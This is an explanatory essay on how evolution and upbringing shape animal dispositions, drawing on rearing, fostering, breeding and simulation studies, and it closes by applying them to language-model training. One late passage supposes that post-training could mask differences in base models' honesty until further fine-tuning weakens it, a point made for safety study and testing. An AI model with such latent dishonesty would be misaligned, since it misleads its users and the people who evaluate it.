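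The project probably underestimates the benefit of foster care, because it didn't stop the other children from leaving institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. Even so, a follow-up at 16, *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, found less irritability in the foster group. A year or two of early experience had shaped a disposition, though not fixed it completely, and the effect was still visible in adolescence.

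### Inherited or picked up from others

Cecilia Heyes thinks psychologists have credited evolution with too much. Her clearest example is imitation. To copy a frown, a baby has to connect the sight of another person's face with a movement of its own face, which it can't see. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* explains her view that babies learn these connections through ordinary association, which links things that happen together. When an adult frowns back at a frowning baby, for example, the baby sees a frown while making one. Many researchers have instead assumed an inborn mechanism, because the task seems so difficult. Heyes is more cautious about language, which isn't her speciality, but she thinks there is a strong case against an innate language module of the kind Chomsky proposed.

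She calls such abilities "cognitive gadgets". In her view, people pass on ways of thinking as well as facts and tools, and culture gradually improves them. Evolution still contributes what *The cultural evolution of teaching* calls a "genetic starter kit": more tolerance of other people, more attention to them, better associative learning, and better control over one's thoughts and actions. None of this is specific to imitation or teaching. A skill that nearly every child can pick up from nearly every adult would look inborn even if it wasn't.

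Nativists, who think more of these abilities are inborn, can point out that babies often copy an adult's pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes this as a sign that humans are predisposed to learn from others, but cautions that most research of this kind doesn't test for evolved cognitive abilities directly. The newborn experiments are a stronger reply, because a five-day-old has had so little time to be taught. Heyes could accept a newborn's interest in faces, or even in helpful balls, as part of the starter kit, but she would find it much harder to accommodate an inborn concept of justice.

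Twin studies can't settle this. They estimate heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance due to genes}}{\text{total variance}}$$

High heritability doesn't mean that a trait is fixed at birth. Height is highly heritable in rich countries, yet people there grew much taller during the twentieth century as diets and health improved. Having ten fingers is about as innate as a trait can be, but its heritability may be low, because many people with fewer lost the others in accidents. Genes can also work through experience. If a naturally cheerful baby gets more smiles from adults and becomes sociable as a result, a twin study counts the resulting difference in sociability as genetic.

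The human evidence is much stronger for biases that steer learning than for fully formed moral dispositions. For example, a baby's tendency to look at faces keeps its attention on the people it will learn from, but doesn't make it kind. A language model has no comparable influence over its own pretraining, since it trains on whatever text the developer supplies.

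## What rearing, cross-fostering and breeding experiments show in animals

Biologists can raise animals in darkness or with a mother of another species. Psychologists can't do either with babies, who have had some experience of people even by five days old. Biologists can also keep the upbringing similar and vary the ancestry, by raising two species alike or by breeding for one trait over many generations. AI researchers can run a comparable test by swapping the fine-tuning data of two base models.

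### Chicks that hatch in the dark

Chicks suit this work because they can walk on their first day, don't need a parent, and can stay in darkness until a test begins. *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that human babies, by contrast, can't go without early learning.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks hatched in complete darkness. A few hours after hatching, each chick spent six minutes in a narrow runway with a screen at either end. The screens showed films of 13 moving points of light. In one film the points followed the joints of a walking hen, in another they turned together like a solid object, and in a third they wandered at random. The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near either of the other two.

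Their preference was crude, though. They liked a walking cat, a predator, as much as the hen. They also liked a scrambled hen, in which each point kept its own movement but started from a different place, so that people no longer saw a hen. Vallortigara and colleagues think chicks respond to the semi-rigid way that vertebrates move, in which two points on the same leg stay a fixed distance apart while both move relative to the body. A chick doesn't normally need a more specific preference, because the first animal it meets is usually its mother, and it imprints on her, forming a strong early attachment.

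Before the test, each chick walked on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had found that such preferences need physical activity to develop. The preference is therefore innate in that it requires no experience of other animals, but it does require some activity.

*The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarises other experiments in which inexperienced chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a red box. The hen's head alone attracted them as much as the whole bird, and a stuffed duck or polecat also attracted them. In one experiment, chicks that imprinted on the box and then spent time with the stuffed hen shifted their preference towards the hen, but chicks that met the hen first did not shift to the box. The inherited bias seems to have affected how long a learned attachment lasted as well as how it began.

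Monkeys also start with a general bias that experience narrows. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months. They still preferred both monkey and human faces to other things. After seeing only monkey faces or only human faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen.

Inherited biases can also differ between the sexes. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of hens made of points of light to inexperienced chicks. Female chicks preferred pairs facing each other to pairs standing back to back, while males had no preference.

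### The same experience for a chick and a network

Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in chambers where screens show a single virtual object, so the researchers control nearly everything the chicks see. When one screen later shows that object from a new angle and another shows an unfamiliar object, the chicks tend to go to the familiar one. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts the chicks with machine learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn to recognise objects.

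*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) made the comparison fairer. The researchers copied the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated animal around it, and trained convolutional networks on the images it would have seen. The networks passed the same tests as the chicks. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) got a similar result with transformers, the architecture behind language models, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. These transformers learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. Chicks may rely on something similar, since Wood found that they need to see objects change smoothly to develop this kind of recognition.

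The results support Knoche's argument that many comparisons of the data used by animals and networks are unfair to the networks. Even one object gives a chick a great many images over a week, and a network that starts from random weights can apparently learn as much from them as a chick does. But the networks matched the chicks only at recognition. To test the networks, the researchers had to train a separate classifier on their output. A chick needs no classifier because it wants to be near the object and walks over to it. Nothing in the networks' training gave them that attachment, which is closer to a disposition than the ability to recognise a shape is.

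### Lessons that come easily

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some rats then got electric shocks, and others were made ill, for example with X-rays. Garcia (1981) recalls that shock made the rats avoid bright, noisy water but not sweet water, while illness made them avoid sweet water but not bright, noisy water. His team later repeated the experiment with food pellets that varied in size or taste. Rats that got shocks avoided the size that went with the shock, and rats that became ill avoided the taste that went with the illness.

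The rats seem to have connected taste more readily with illness, and light and noise more readily with pain. If they had only noticed taste more than light and noise, they would also have avoided sweet water after a shock, and they didn't. In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan found a similar split in one-day-old rats, which connected taste with illness and the texture of a surface with shock. These rats were too young to have learned this from a lifetime of eating, as adult rats might have.

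Monkeys show prepared learning when they learn from one another. Most laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys aren't afraid of snakes, but they quickly become afraid after watching a frightened monkey. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers the same way. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake. Then they edited the tapes so that the same monkeys, making the same movements, appeared afraid of either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers.

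Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other in 12 sessions. Before and after the sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or artificial flowers to get food. Both groups reached quickly at first. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated much longer and showed signs of fear, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage, while the flower group took the food as before. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. These monkeys had apparently inherited a readiness to become afraid of snakes and similar animals, but not the fear itself.

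Cook and Mineka could rule out some simpler explanations. In the second experiment, every monkey saw both toys and the same displays of terror. If the tapes had merely made the monkeys nervous, those that saw a terrified monkey with the rabbit should also have become afraid of the crocodile, but they didn't. An earlier experiment had shown that monkeys learn about flowers easily enough when flowers signal food.

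A mismatch in the tapes is harder to rule out. The filmed monkeys were actually reacting to snakes, so their behaviour may have looked less convincing when paired with a flower or a rabbit. It is also unclear what the observers recognised. They might have inherited something like an image of a snake, or only a wariness of long, low shapes, in which case they may have learned to fear the crocodile because it looked a bit like a snake.

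The evidence for prepared fears in people is weaker. Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that people easily acquire fears of things that endangered their ancestors, which would explain why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets. In a typical experiment, researchers pair pictures of snakes or flowers with electric shocks, then stop the shocks and measure how long people's skin keeps responding to the pictures. In a 2018 review by Åhs and colleagues, only 10 of the 27 tests listed found that responses to snakes and spiders lasted significantly longer than responses to the comparison pictures.

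Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness and resistance*, objects that counting successes is misleading when studies are small. He estimates that the effect accounts for only about 1.2% of the variation in responses when results from the group that first reported it are excluded. The median study had 54 participants, which gave it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect that small. If the chance was 40%, about 10 of the 26 tests he considers usable would succeed, compared with one or two if there were no effect. He concludes that the effect is probably real but may be too weak to explain phobias.

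The human results don't count strongly against Cook and Mineka's. Most people in the human experiments have heard about snakes since childhood, which wasn't true of the monkeys. The human experiments also mainly measure how long a response lasts, while Cook and Mineka measured whether a fear formed at all. But experience can clearly produce fears that evolution didn't prepare. Scimex's *Are you more afraid of modern or ancestral threats?* (2026) describes a study by Eva Landová and colleagues in which pictures of modern threats were as likely as pictures of ancestral ones to cause a bodily reaction, although heights and venomous snakes made people sweat more than firearms did.

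### Lambs with goat mothers

In a cross-fostering experiment, an animal grows up with a mother that didn't give birth to it. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, did this with sheep and goats, which form close bonds with individual offspring. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998) reports that 21 lambs had goat mothers and 18 kids had sheep mothers.

*Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) explains the controls. The fostered animals lived in mixed groups, so they always had company of their own species. Some also grew up with a foster sibling of their own species, and others with one of their foster mother's species. Sheep and goats raised by mothers of their own species lived in the same groups and, as adults, chose to mate only with their own kind, so familiarity with the other species was not enough to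 change their preferences.

Some of the young animals' habits shifted toward those of their foster mother's species. Goats normally play and groom themselves more than sheep do, and the fostered lambs did both more than usual while the fostered kids did less. But the animals' aggression, calls, climbing and browsing on shrubs stayed typical of their own species.

As adults, the fostered males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species. They also preferred photographs of that species' faces. Having a sibling of their own species made no difference. Fostered females' preferences shifted in the same direction, but less strongly.

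The researchers then moved the animals into flocks of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years. Within one or two years, the females had switched to mating only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in the other. Males castrated within two days of birth behaved much like intact ones, so the difference doesn't depend on testosterone from the testes during the animals' upbringing. Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently, and thinks hormones acting on the brain before birth are the most likely cause.

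These males' early learned preference outlasted years of contrary experience, although they sometimes mated with their own species, especially when they had no alternative. A late change of surroundings therefore can't be relied on to undo what an animal learned early, and whether it does may depend on something inherited. The experiment had only 39 fostered animals, split by sex, species and type of sibling, so it couldn't have detected small effects of siblings.

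Other cross-fostering experiments have had less symmetrical results. Kendrick describes work on rats in which the pups of inattentive mothers learned better if an attentive mother raised them. But pups born to attentive mothers kept their advantage even when an inattentive mother raised them. He suggests they had inherited it, but a birth mother also affects her young in the womb, and cross-fostering at birth can't separate that effect from inheritance.

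### Foxes that people bred for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in the Soviet Union. He started with 30 males and 100 females, and bred from the foxes that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after him, reported in 1999 that the foxes got no training and only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. She reported that 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth belonged to an "elite" that sought out people, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters.

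Trut's team also moved newborn cubs between mothers, and transplanted embryos to control for the effects of the womb. Combining these tests with crossbreeding, they estimated that about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people was genetic. Much of the variation could therefore come from experience and chance, even in foxes famous for being bred to be tame.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes two claims often made in popular accounts of Belyaev's experiment: that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations, and that floppy ears, curly tails and white patches appeared as by-products of tameness. The founders came from Soviet fur farms, whose foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding since the 1880s. In 1928, a Canadian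 fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. DNA from 24 foxes in the experiment also pointed to Canadian ancestry.

Several of the physical traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms, and they weren't very common in Belyaev's line. Lord and colleagues report white patches in 12% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%). Because both populations descended from few animals, even large differences in such traits could be due to chance. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to their paper, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait were too strict.

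The dispute is mostly about ears, tails and coats. The finding that selection made the foxes tamer still stands, but selection had less to do, because Belyaev was increasing a friendliness that some of the foxes already had. That is much faster than waiting for new mutations. Lord and colleagues note that he got quick results with rats that already lived near people, but had to give up on wild river otters because few of them would breed in captivity. Selection on the foxes resembled post-training as Marks and colleagues describe it, in that both bring out something an earlier process supplied.

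Selection also changed when foxes learn about people. In Trut's account, ordinary farm fox cubs start to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and cubs from the selected line start at nine weeks or later. The selected cubs therefore have longer to get used to people before fear sets in. They may be tamer partly because they inherit this longer period for learning, and a selected cub that never met a person during that period might not become very tame.

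### Dog and wolf puppies

Dogs descend from wolves but usually have far more contact with people, so an ordinary comparison of the two can't separate the effects of ancestry and upbringing. Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, aged 5 to 18 weeks, and gave the wolves more human contact than the dogs. People fed the wolf puppies by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while the dogs lived mainly with their mothers and littermates.

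The dogs were still about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. In another test, a person hid food in one of two bowls and pointed to that bowl. Of the 31 dogs tested, 17 chose the right bowl more often than chance would predict, but none of the 26 wolves did. The two species did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the wolves weren't worse at tests in general.

The dogs had less experience of people than the wolves did, so greater experience can't explain these differences. But the dogs were retrievers from a programme that breeds assistance dogs, and generations of breeders had favoured animals that cooperate with people. Village street dogs, which nobody has bred for such work, might differ less from the wolves.

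Hand-raised wolves can become attached to people. In 2005, Topál and colleagues found little sign of this in 16-week-old wolves, using a test that psychologists designed for human infants and their carers. Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) then hand-raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs in the same way from the age of ten days, and gave them a similar test at 23 weeks. Both species sought more contact with a familiar person than with a stranger. The wolves also paced nervously when the stranger was in the room and calmed down when the familiar person came back. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the capacity to bond with a human carer existed before people domesticated dogs.

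Friendliness towards people therefore seems to involve at least two dispositions. Attachment to a carer develops from an evolved readiness and the right upbringing, much like a chick's imprinting or a monkey's fear of snakes. Willingness to approach strangers depends more on ancestry, since even extensive human contact didn't make the wolves as willing as the dogs. Few traits in these experiments come entirely from one source. The fostered goats' climbing followed their ancestry, while the males' choice of mates followed their upbringing, though even that choice presumably required an inherited tendency to take the mother as a model.

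## When selection builds a behaviour in and when it leaves it to learning

Selection apparently built in the fostered goats' climbing but left the males' choice of mate largely to learning. Which it does depends mainly on how stable the environment is across generations, how reliable the cues an animal gets during its life are, how harmful its mistakes are, and how long it has to learn. A young goat's mother, for example, is an almost perfectly reliable cue to what goats look like, unless an experimenter has fostered it with another species.

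### Comparing a built-in response with a learned one

Suppose an animal keeps choosing between red and yellow berries, and one colour makes it slightly ill. A built-in preference is right with probability $p$. An animal that learns reaches accuracy $q$ in the end, but its early mistakes lower its lifetime average by $c$. Selection should build the preference in when

$$p > q - c$$

With $q = 0.98$ and $c = 0.10$, the learner averages 0.88. A built-in taste for red does better than learning if the red berries have been the safe ones for 95% of animals, but worse if they have been safe for only 60%.

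Stability across generations determines $p$, and the reliability of cues limits $q$. The value of $c$ depends on how long the animal lives. Suppose it guesses for its first 21 choices, getting half of them right, and then chooses with 98% accuracy. Over a life of 100 choices, $c$ is 0.10, as above. Over 1,000 choices, $c$ falls to 0.01 and the learner averages 0.97, so even the preference that is right 95% of the time should be left to learning. Over 50 choices, the learner averages only 0.78.

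In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens propose a similar rule and test it on captive blue jays. A jay could follow a signal or keep choosing the option that was usually right. Their model predicts that the jay should follow the signal when the signal is right more often than that option is, which is the same comparison with $c$ set to zero.

The example counts all mistakes equally, but a monkey that has to learn about venomous snakes by being careless near one may die the first time. It also ignores what else an animal could be doing while it learns, although Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, argue that such opportunity costs affect when learning should evolve. Finally, it treats each animal's luck as separate. If the safe berry changes for a whole population at once, a preference that is right 95%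 of the time is wrong for every animal in one generation out of twenty, and one such generation might end the lineage.

An animal can also combine built-in behaviour with learning. It can start with a default and revise it, or learn some things more readily than others, as rats do when they associate tastes with illness. It can also learn only at certain ages. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods*, found that if cues become less reliable as an animal grows up, selection favours sensitive periods only early in life.

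### Fruit flies with different histories

Biologists can rarely check such rules against an animal's past, because they don't know how reliable its ancestors' cues were. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes this as one reason direct tests are difficult. Researchers can instead control that history in fruit flies, which go through dozens of generations in a few years.

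Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens did this in two experiments. The first, *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), ran for 30 generations and varied how consistently the same action was best, which corresponds to $p$, and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the best action, which limits $q$. In theory, learning should evolve when the best action keeps changing but experience is a good guide to it. A fixed preference should do better when the best action stays the same or experience is misleading. Dunlap's thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009), reports that the two factors together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

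The second experiment, published in 2014, was about what flies learn most easily. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a blog post, explains that flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in smell and colour. The flies had earlier encountered quinine, a bitter substance, together with these cues. In some populations, colour was the more reliable guide to which site to avoid, and in others smell was. After 40 generations, according to Dunlap's thesis, flies from populations where smell was more reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from populations where colour was more reliable did the reverse.

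Before Dunlap's experiment, biologists could explain a monkey's readiness to fear snakes only by guessing at its ancestors' lives. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news service, that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Her experiment produced prepared learning from a known history, so it is much stronger evidence that reliability causes prepared learning. It doesn't show that the same history would produce a fear as specific as a monkey's, since the flies' ancestors could already learn about both smell and colour.

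Other fruit-fly experiments complicate the rule. In one set, the same fruit was the right place to lay eggs in every generation, yet flies that had a chance to learn still evolved to learn better. This may be because their inborn preference started out weak. The rule compares learning with a good built-in response, which selection first has to produce.

### One useful setting in a million

Some behaviours are hard for selection to build in because their parts are useless separately. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, which gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Only one combination helped the organism. A network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none, so selection could not favour networks that were only partly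 correct.

Hinton and Nowlan then let some connections be learned. Each connection had its own gene, which could be right, wrong or learnable. A learnable gene gave the organism a switch instead of a fixed connection. During its life, the organism tried random switch settings and stopped if it found the useful combination. The remaining details come from *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). There were 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 learning trials. At the start, half the genes were learnable, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Organisms that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents.

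In the first generation, the chance that an organism has no wrong genes is $0.75^{20}$, or about 3 in 1,000. All the others will fail however long they practise. The three or so in 1,000 that could succeed typically have about 13 switches, which gives 8,192 combinations, so 1,000 random tries find the right one about 11% of the time. With only 10 switches, there are 1,024 combinations and the chance rises to about 62%. On these figures, we should expect a success within the first few generations.

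The successful organism then has many offspring, which inherit some of its genes but not its switch settings. Offspring with more right genes have fewer switches to set, so they tend to succeed sooner. Over the generations, right genes therefore replace the wrong ones and some of the learnable ones. Houghton reports that the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20.

This is the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Learning guides selection even though nothing an animal learns gets into its genes. Hinton and Nowlan compare it to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. Without learning, their simulated evolution never solved the problem. Even if an organism had been born with all 20 connections right, mating would probably have broken up the combination. They calculated that such an organism would have fewer than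 one equally good descendant on average without learning, and more than one with it.

Learning let the search use fewer organisms, though not necessarily fewer trials. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms is 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so combinations. But each organism could make up to 1,000 trials, so there may have been up to 20 million trials. This still saves a species time and energy, because trying a new setting takes much less of both than growing a new animal.

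### Why some connections stayed learnable

Selection left some genes learnable even though the correct setting never changed. In Houghton's account, about 45% of the genes, or about 9 of the 20, were still learnable when the mix stopped changing.

Hinton and Nowlan argue that there is little pressure to build in the last few connections. An organism with three connections left to learn has only eight combinations to try, so it needs about eight of its 1,000 trials. The argument is weaker for nine connections, which take about 500 trials, because one more right gene would halve that number and selection should still favour it. Chance may explain why that many stay learnable. If the whole population descends from a few early successes that all had a learnable gene at some position, mixing their genes can't bring the right one back.

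So an animal may learn something even though its environment has never varied, either because it learns quickly enough that an innate version would add little advantage, or because the necessary gene is missing. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish the Baldwin effect from the more common argument that animals learn because their surroundings are unpredictable. Learning can also slow genetic change, because if a fly with poor genes can learn to do nearly as well as a fly with good ones, selection favours the good genes only weakly. Fruit-fly experiments have found both this effect and the opposite one.

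The simulation assumes that an organism knows when it has found the right combination. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability has to evolve first, and they suggest that some traits now present from birth may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. They accept that the effect matters only when the problem would be hard to solve without learning. If half an ability is usually of some use, ordinary selection can build it step by step. Nobody knows how often problems in real evolution have anything like one useful setting in a million.

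Houghton showed that cooperation can help too. His organisms couldn't learn, but they worked in groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each connection, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, and then more slowly to nearly 20. With 16 right genes per member, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little selection pressure to gain the rest. In both simulations, selection for better genes weakened once something else reliably made up for the missing ones.

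### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied the choice between building in and learning with gradient descent as the outer loop. They gave an agent a life of $T$ choices between two levers. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payment $\mu$ that stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives, and it is usually a bad bet:

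$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2)$$

The average of $\mu$ over many lives is therefore −1, and $\sigma_p$ controls how much it varies. Each payment also includes random noise of size $\sigma_l$, so an agent may have to pull the uncertain lever several times to find out whether it is good. If the agent tries it $n$ times and then sticks with whichever lever seems better, its expected total is

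$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,P(\hat\mu > 0)\big]$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$. The first term is the average cost of exploring, and the second is what it earns later by using what it found.

If $\sigma_p = 1$, the safe lever is better in about 84% of lives. Knowing $\mu$ exactly would raise the average reward by about 0.083 per choice, because the agent could switch levers in the other 16%. In a life of 100 choices, seven exploratory pulls can therefore increase the average total reward if they reveal enough about $\mu$, but eight can't, even if they reveal it exactly. In a life of 10 choices, even one exploratory pull lowers the average total.

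Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions in which the best agent explores and conditions in which it always takes the safe lever. An agent should not explore when the uncertain lever is almost never better, which is the usual reason for building a behaviour in. It also should not explore when the uncertain lever might well be better but finding out would take too long. So a built-in response can be best even in a changing environment, if learning would take up too much of the animal's life.

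They then trained recurrent networks, which keep a running memory in their activity, on many such lives. Gradient descent changed the weights only between lives, so within a life a network had to adapt through its activity, much as a language model adapts to a prompt. The networks roughly matched the theory. Some explored and then chose the better lever, while others took the safe one every time, even in lives where it was the worse choice.

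Near the boundary, the same training could produce either a built-in behaviour or learning. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, in conditions where learning was slightly better. Some networks explored, while others never touched the uncertain lever. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. The variation near the boundary makes it hard to infer from one trained network what a training method will produce.

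A second experiment used a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of 11. Networks trained for short lives went straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for even longer lives first searched for the large one. Networks did not adjust their strategy well when their lives were longer or shorter than in training, and they earned less as the difference grew.

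### Fast learners and their critics

Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved networks that could do almost nothing at first but learned about ten times faster than others. They scored each network only after some practice, so mistakes during that practice didn't lower its score, and being skilled at birth gave it no direct advantage. The result is therefore consistent with the rule, even though the task was the same in every generation.

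The evolved networks had something useful before training. When Midler and Pan Vazquez tested the pole balancers on thousands of random situations, the evolved networks pushed in the same direction as skilled networks more often than chance, although they dropped the pole almost at once. In the task of matching living things to their attributes, learning time fell steadily over the generations. The late generations also learned to tell all the groups apart at the same time instead of learning the broad categories first.

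eLife published the paper in 2026 with two critical reviews, and Midler and Pan Vazquez had not revised it in response. One reviewer objected that real animals can't inherit every connection strength in such detail because of the genomic bottleneck. The same reviewer wanted a comparison without selection. This seems the most serious criticism, because adding random noise for 4,000 generations tends to make weights larger, and larger starting weights can make a network learn faster and in a less orderly way without any selection for learning. A population that mutated but didn't compete would show how much of the effect comes from larger weights alone.

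The second reviewer argued that the method was not new, because it is close to Hinton and Nowlan's and closer still to later versions of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which also search for starting weights that train well. The reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on settings such as the amount of practice per generation, and cited Keesing and Stork's *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), which seems to show that how much learning helps evolution depends strongly on how much data the learner gets. The reviewer thought that over 4,000 generations the networks may only have evolved to represent each item differently, which would make almost any later sorting task easier.

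The first reviewer also thought that evolving on one task was artificial, because real selection prepares an animal for many. Miconi had already evolved networks on 14 tasks, each with its own rule for turning two signals into a yes or no. One fixed set of answers would have been right only half the time across the tasks. He also scored only the last 100 of each network's 400 trials, so early mistakes didn't count. With $p$ at 0.5 and $c$ at zero, selection should strongly favour learning, and his networks did learn a task that was new to them. This is good evidence that varied tasks can produce a general learner, but he had removed nearly everything that might have favoured instinct.

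### What a developer might fix early

None of these experiments used a language model, so applying their results to one is extrapolation. Lange and Sprekeler's experiment is probably the closest match. A language model's whole training can serve as the outer loop and a single conversation as the lifetime, since the weights stay fixed during the conversation. "Building in" a response then means training the model to give that response regardless of the prompt.

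On that reading, a developer should build in a response when it is right for nearly every user, when the cues in a conversation are poor or easy to fake, and when a mistake would be serious. For example, a coding assistant should probably not have to learn from each new user that deleting the only copy of a database is bad. A user's claim to have a backup is a weak cue, and a single mistake may do permanent damage. The assistant should learn from context whether to indent with tabs or spaces, because programmers disagree about it, the existing file shows which one to use, and a wrong guess takes seconds to fix.

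Honesty seems to need a mixture of built-in and learned behaviour. Very few users want an assistant to deceive them, but a novelist may want it to write a convincing liar. The developer could therefore build in honesty towards the user and leave the honesty of fictional characters to the prompt. This resembles prepared learning more than a fixed reflex, because the model would respond to some cues and ignore others. Dunlap and Stephens's fly experiment makes it plausible that training with reliable and unreliable cues could produce such a difference, but it used smells and colours and had no equivalent of a user who lies to the model.

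The rule doesn't determine at which stage of training to build something in, because pretraining and post-training both happen before the conversation and either could produce a response. Walasek and colleagues' result hints at the timing. Developers can choose what a model sees in training but have little control over what users type, so cues become less reliable after release. If the comparison with animals holds, a model's values should be open to change during training and much less so afterwards.

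A model trained only on short tasks may learn that asking questions or checking its assumptions isn't worth the time, and carry that habit into a job that lasts several days. Lange and Sprekeler saw this kind of failure in a small maze. A developer could test for it by giving a model short and long versions of the same job and checking whether it explores more when it has more time.

Hinton and Nowlan's leftover switches suggest another risk. If a developer compares pretraining recipes only by how honest the finished assistants are, and post-training easily makes all of them honest, the comparison puts almost no pressure on the base model to lean towards honesty. The assistants might then look equally honest until someone weakens the effects of post-training, for example by fine-tuning the model for another purpose. To detect any difference, the developer would have to compare the models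 again after such a change or test the base models before post-training.

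## How evolution shapes what animals want

Selection can also build in a goal and leave the animal to learn how to reach it. A lamb that finds milk rewarding can learn where its mother tends to stand. Other goals are harder to build in. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he knew of no good explanation for how evolution made people care about their social standing.

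Sutskever said that our desire for good-smelling food is easier to explain than our concern for what others think of us. Smells are chemicals that the nose can sense, and genes can guide the growth of connections from its sensors to the neurons that signal reward. The body has no sensor for social standing. To notice that a colleague has lost respect for them, people have to combine tone of voice, choice of words and a memory of last week's meeting, which takes a large part of a trained brain. Yet nearly everyone has this concern, and he believes that it is inborn and evolved fairly recently.

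He considered whether genes might attach reward to whatever activity occurs at a certain spot in the cortex, since its regions are in much the same place from person to person. He rejected this idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

### Concepts that genes can't locate

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had already argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly access anything a brain learns. He compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which of its circuits will hold it, so the developer can't write code in advance that checks how many trees the AI believes there are.

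An animal has its genes before it has any concepts. Genes can build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places. But Turner infers that they can't build a circuit that recognises thoughts of death and responds with fear, or one that recognises when someone else has higher status. He puts the chance that genes directly access several such mental events at about 3%. In his view, people's values must come from simple reward circuits and learning rules acting on experience.

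*The heritability of human values* criticises this position using behaviour genetics. But values can be heritable even if Turner is right, because genetic differences can make some people find company more rewarding than others do, for example, without the genes encoding any value.

A better objection is that genes don't have to specify where a concept will form if they can supply a few rough examples of it. Imprinting seems to work this way. Byrnes sketches a mechanism in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Between about 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude detector in its brain responds to anything that looks vaguely like a mother, and this response trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops, and the gosling keeps following that particular object, whether it's a goose or a boot, even though its genes don't describe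 it.

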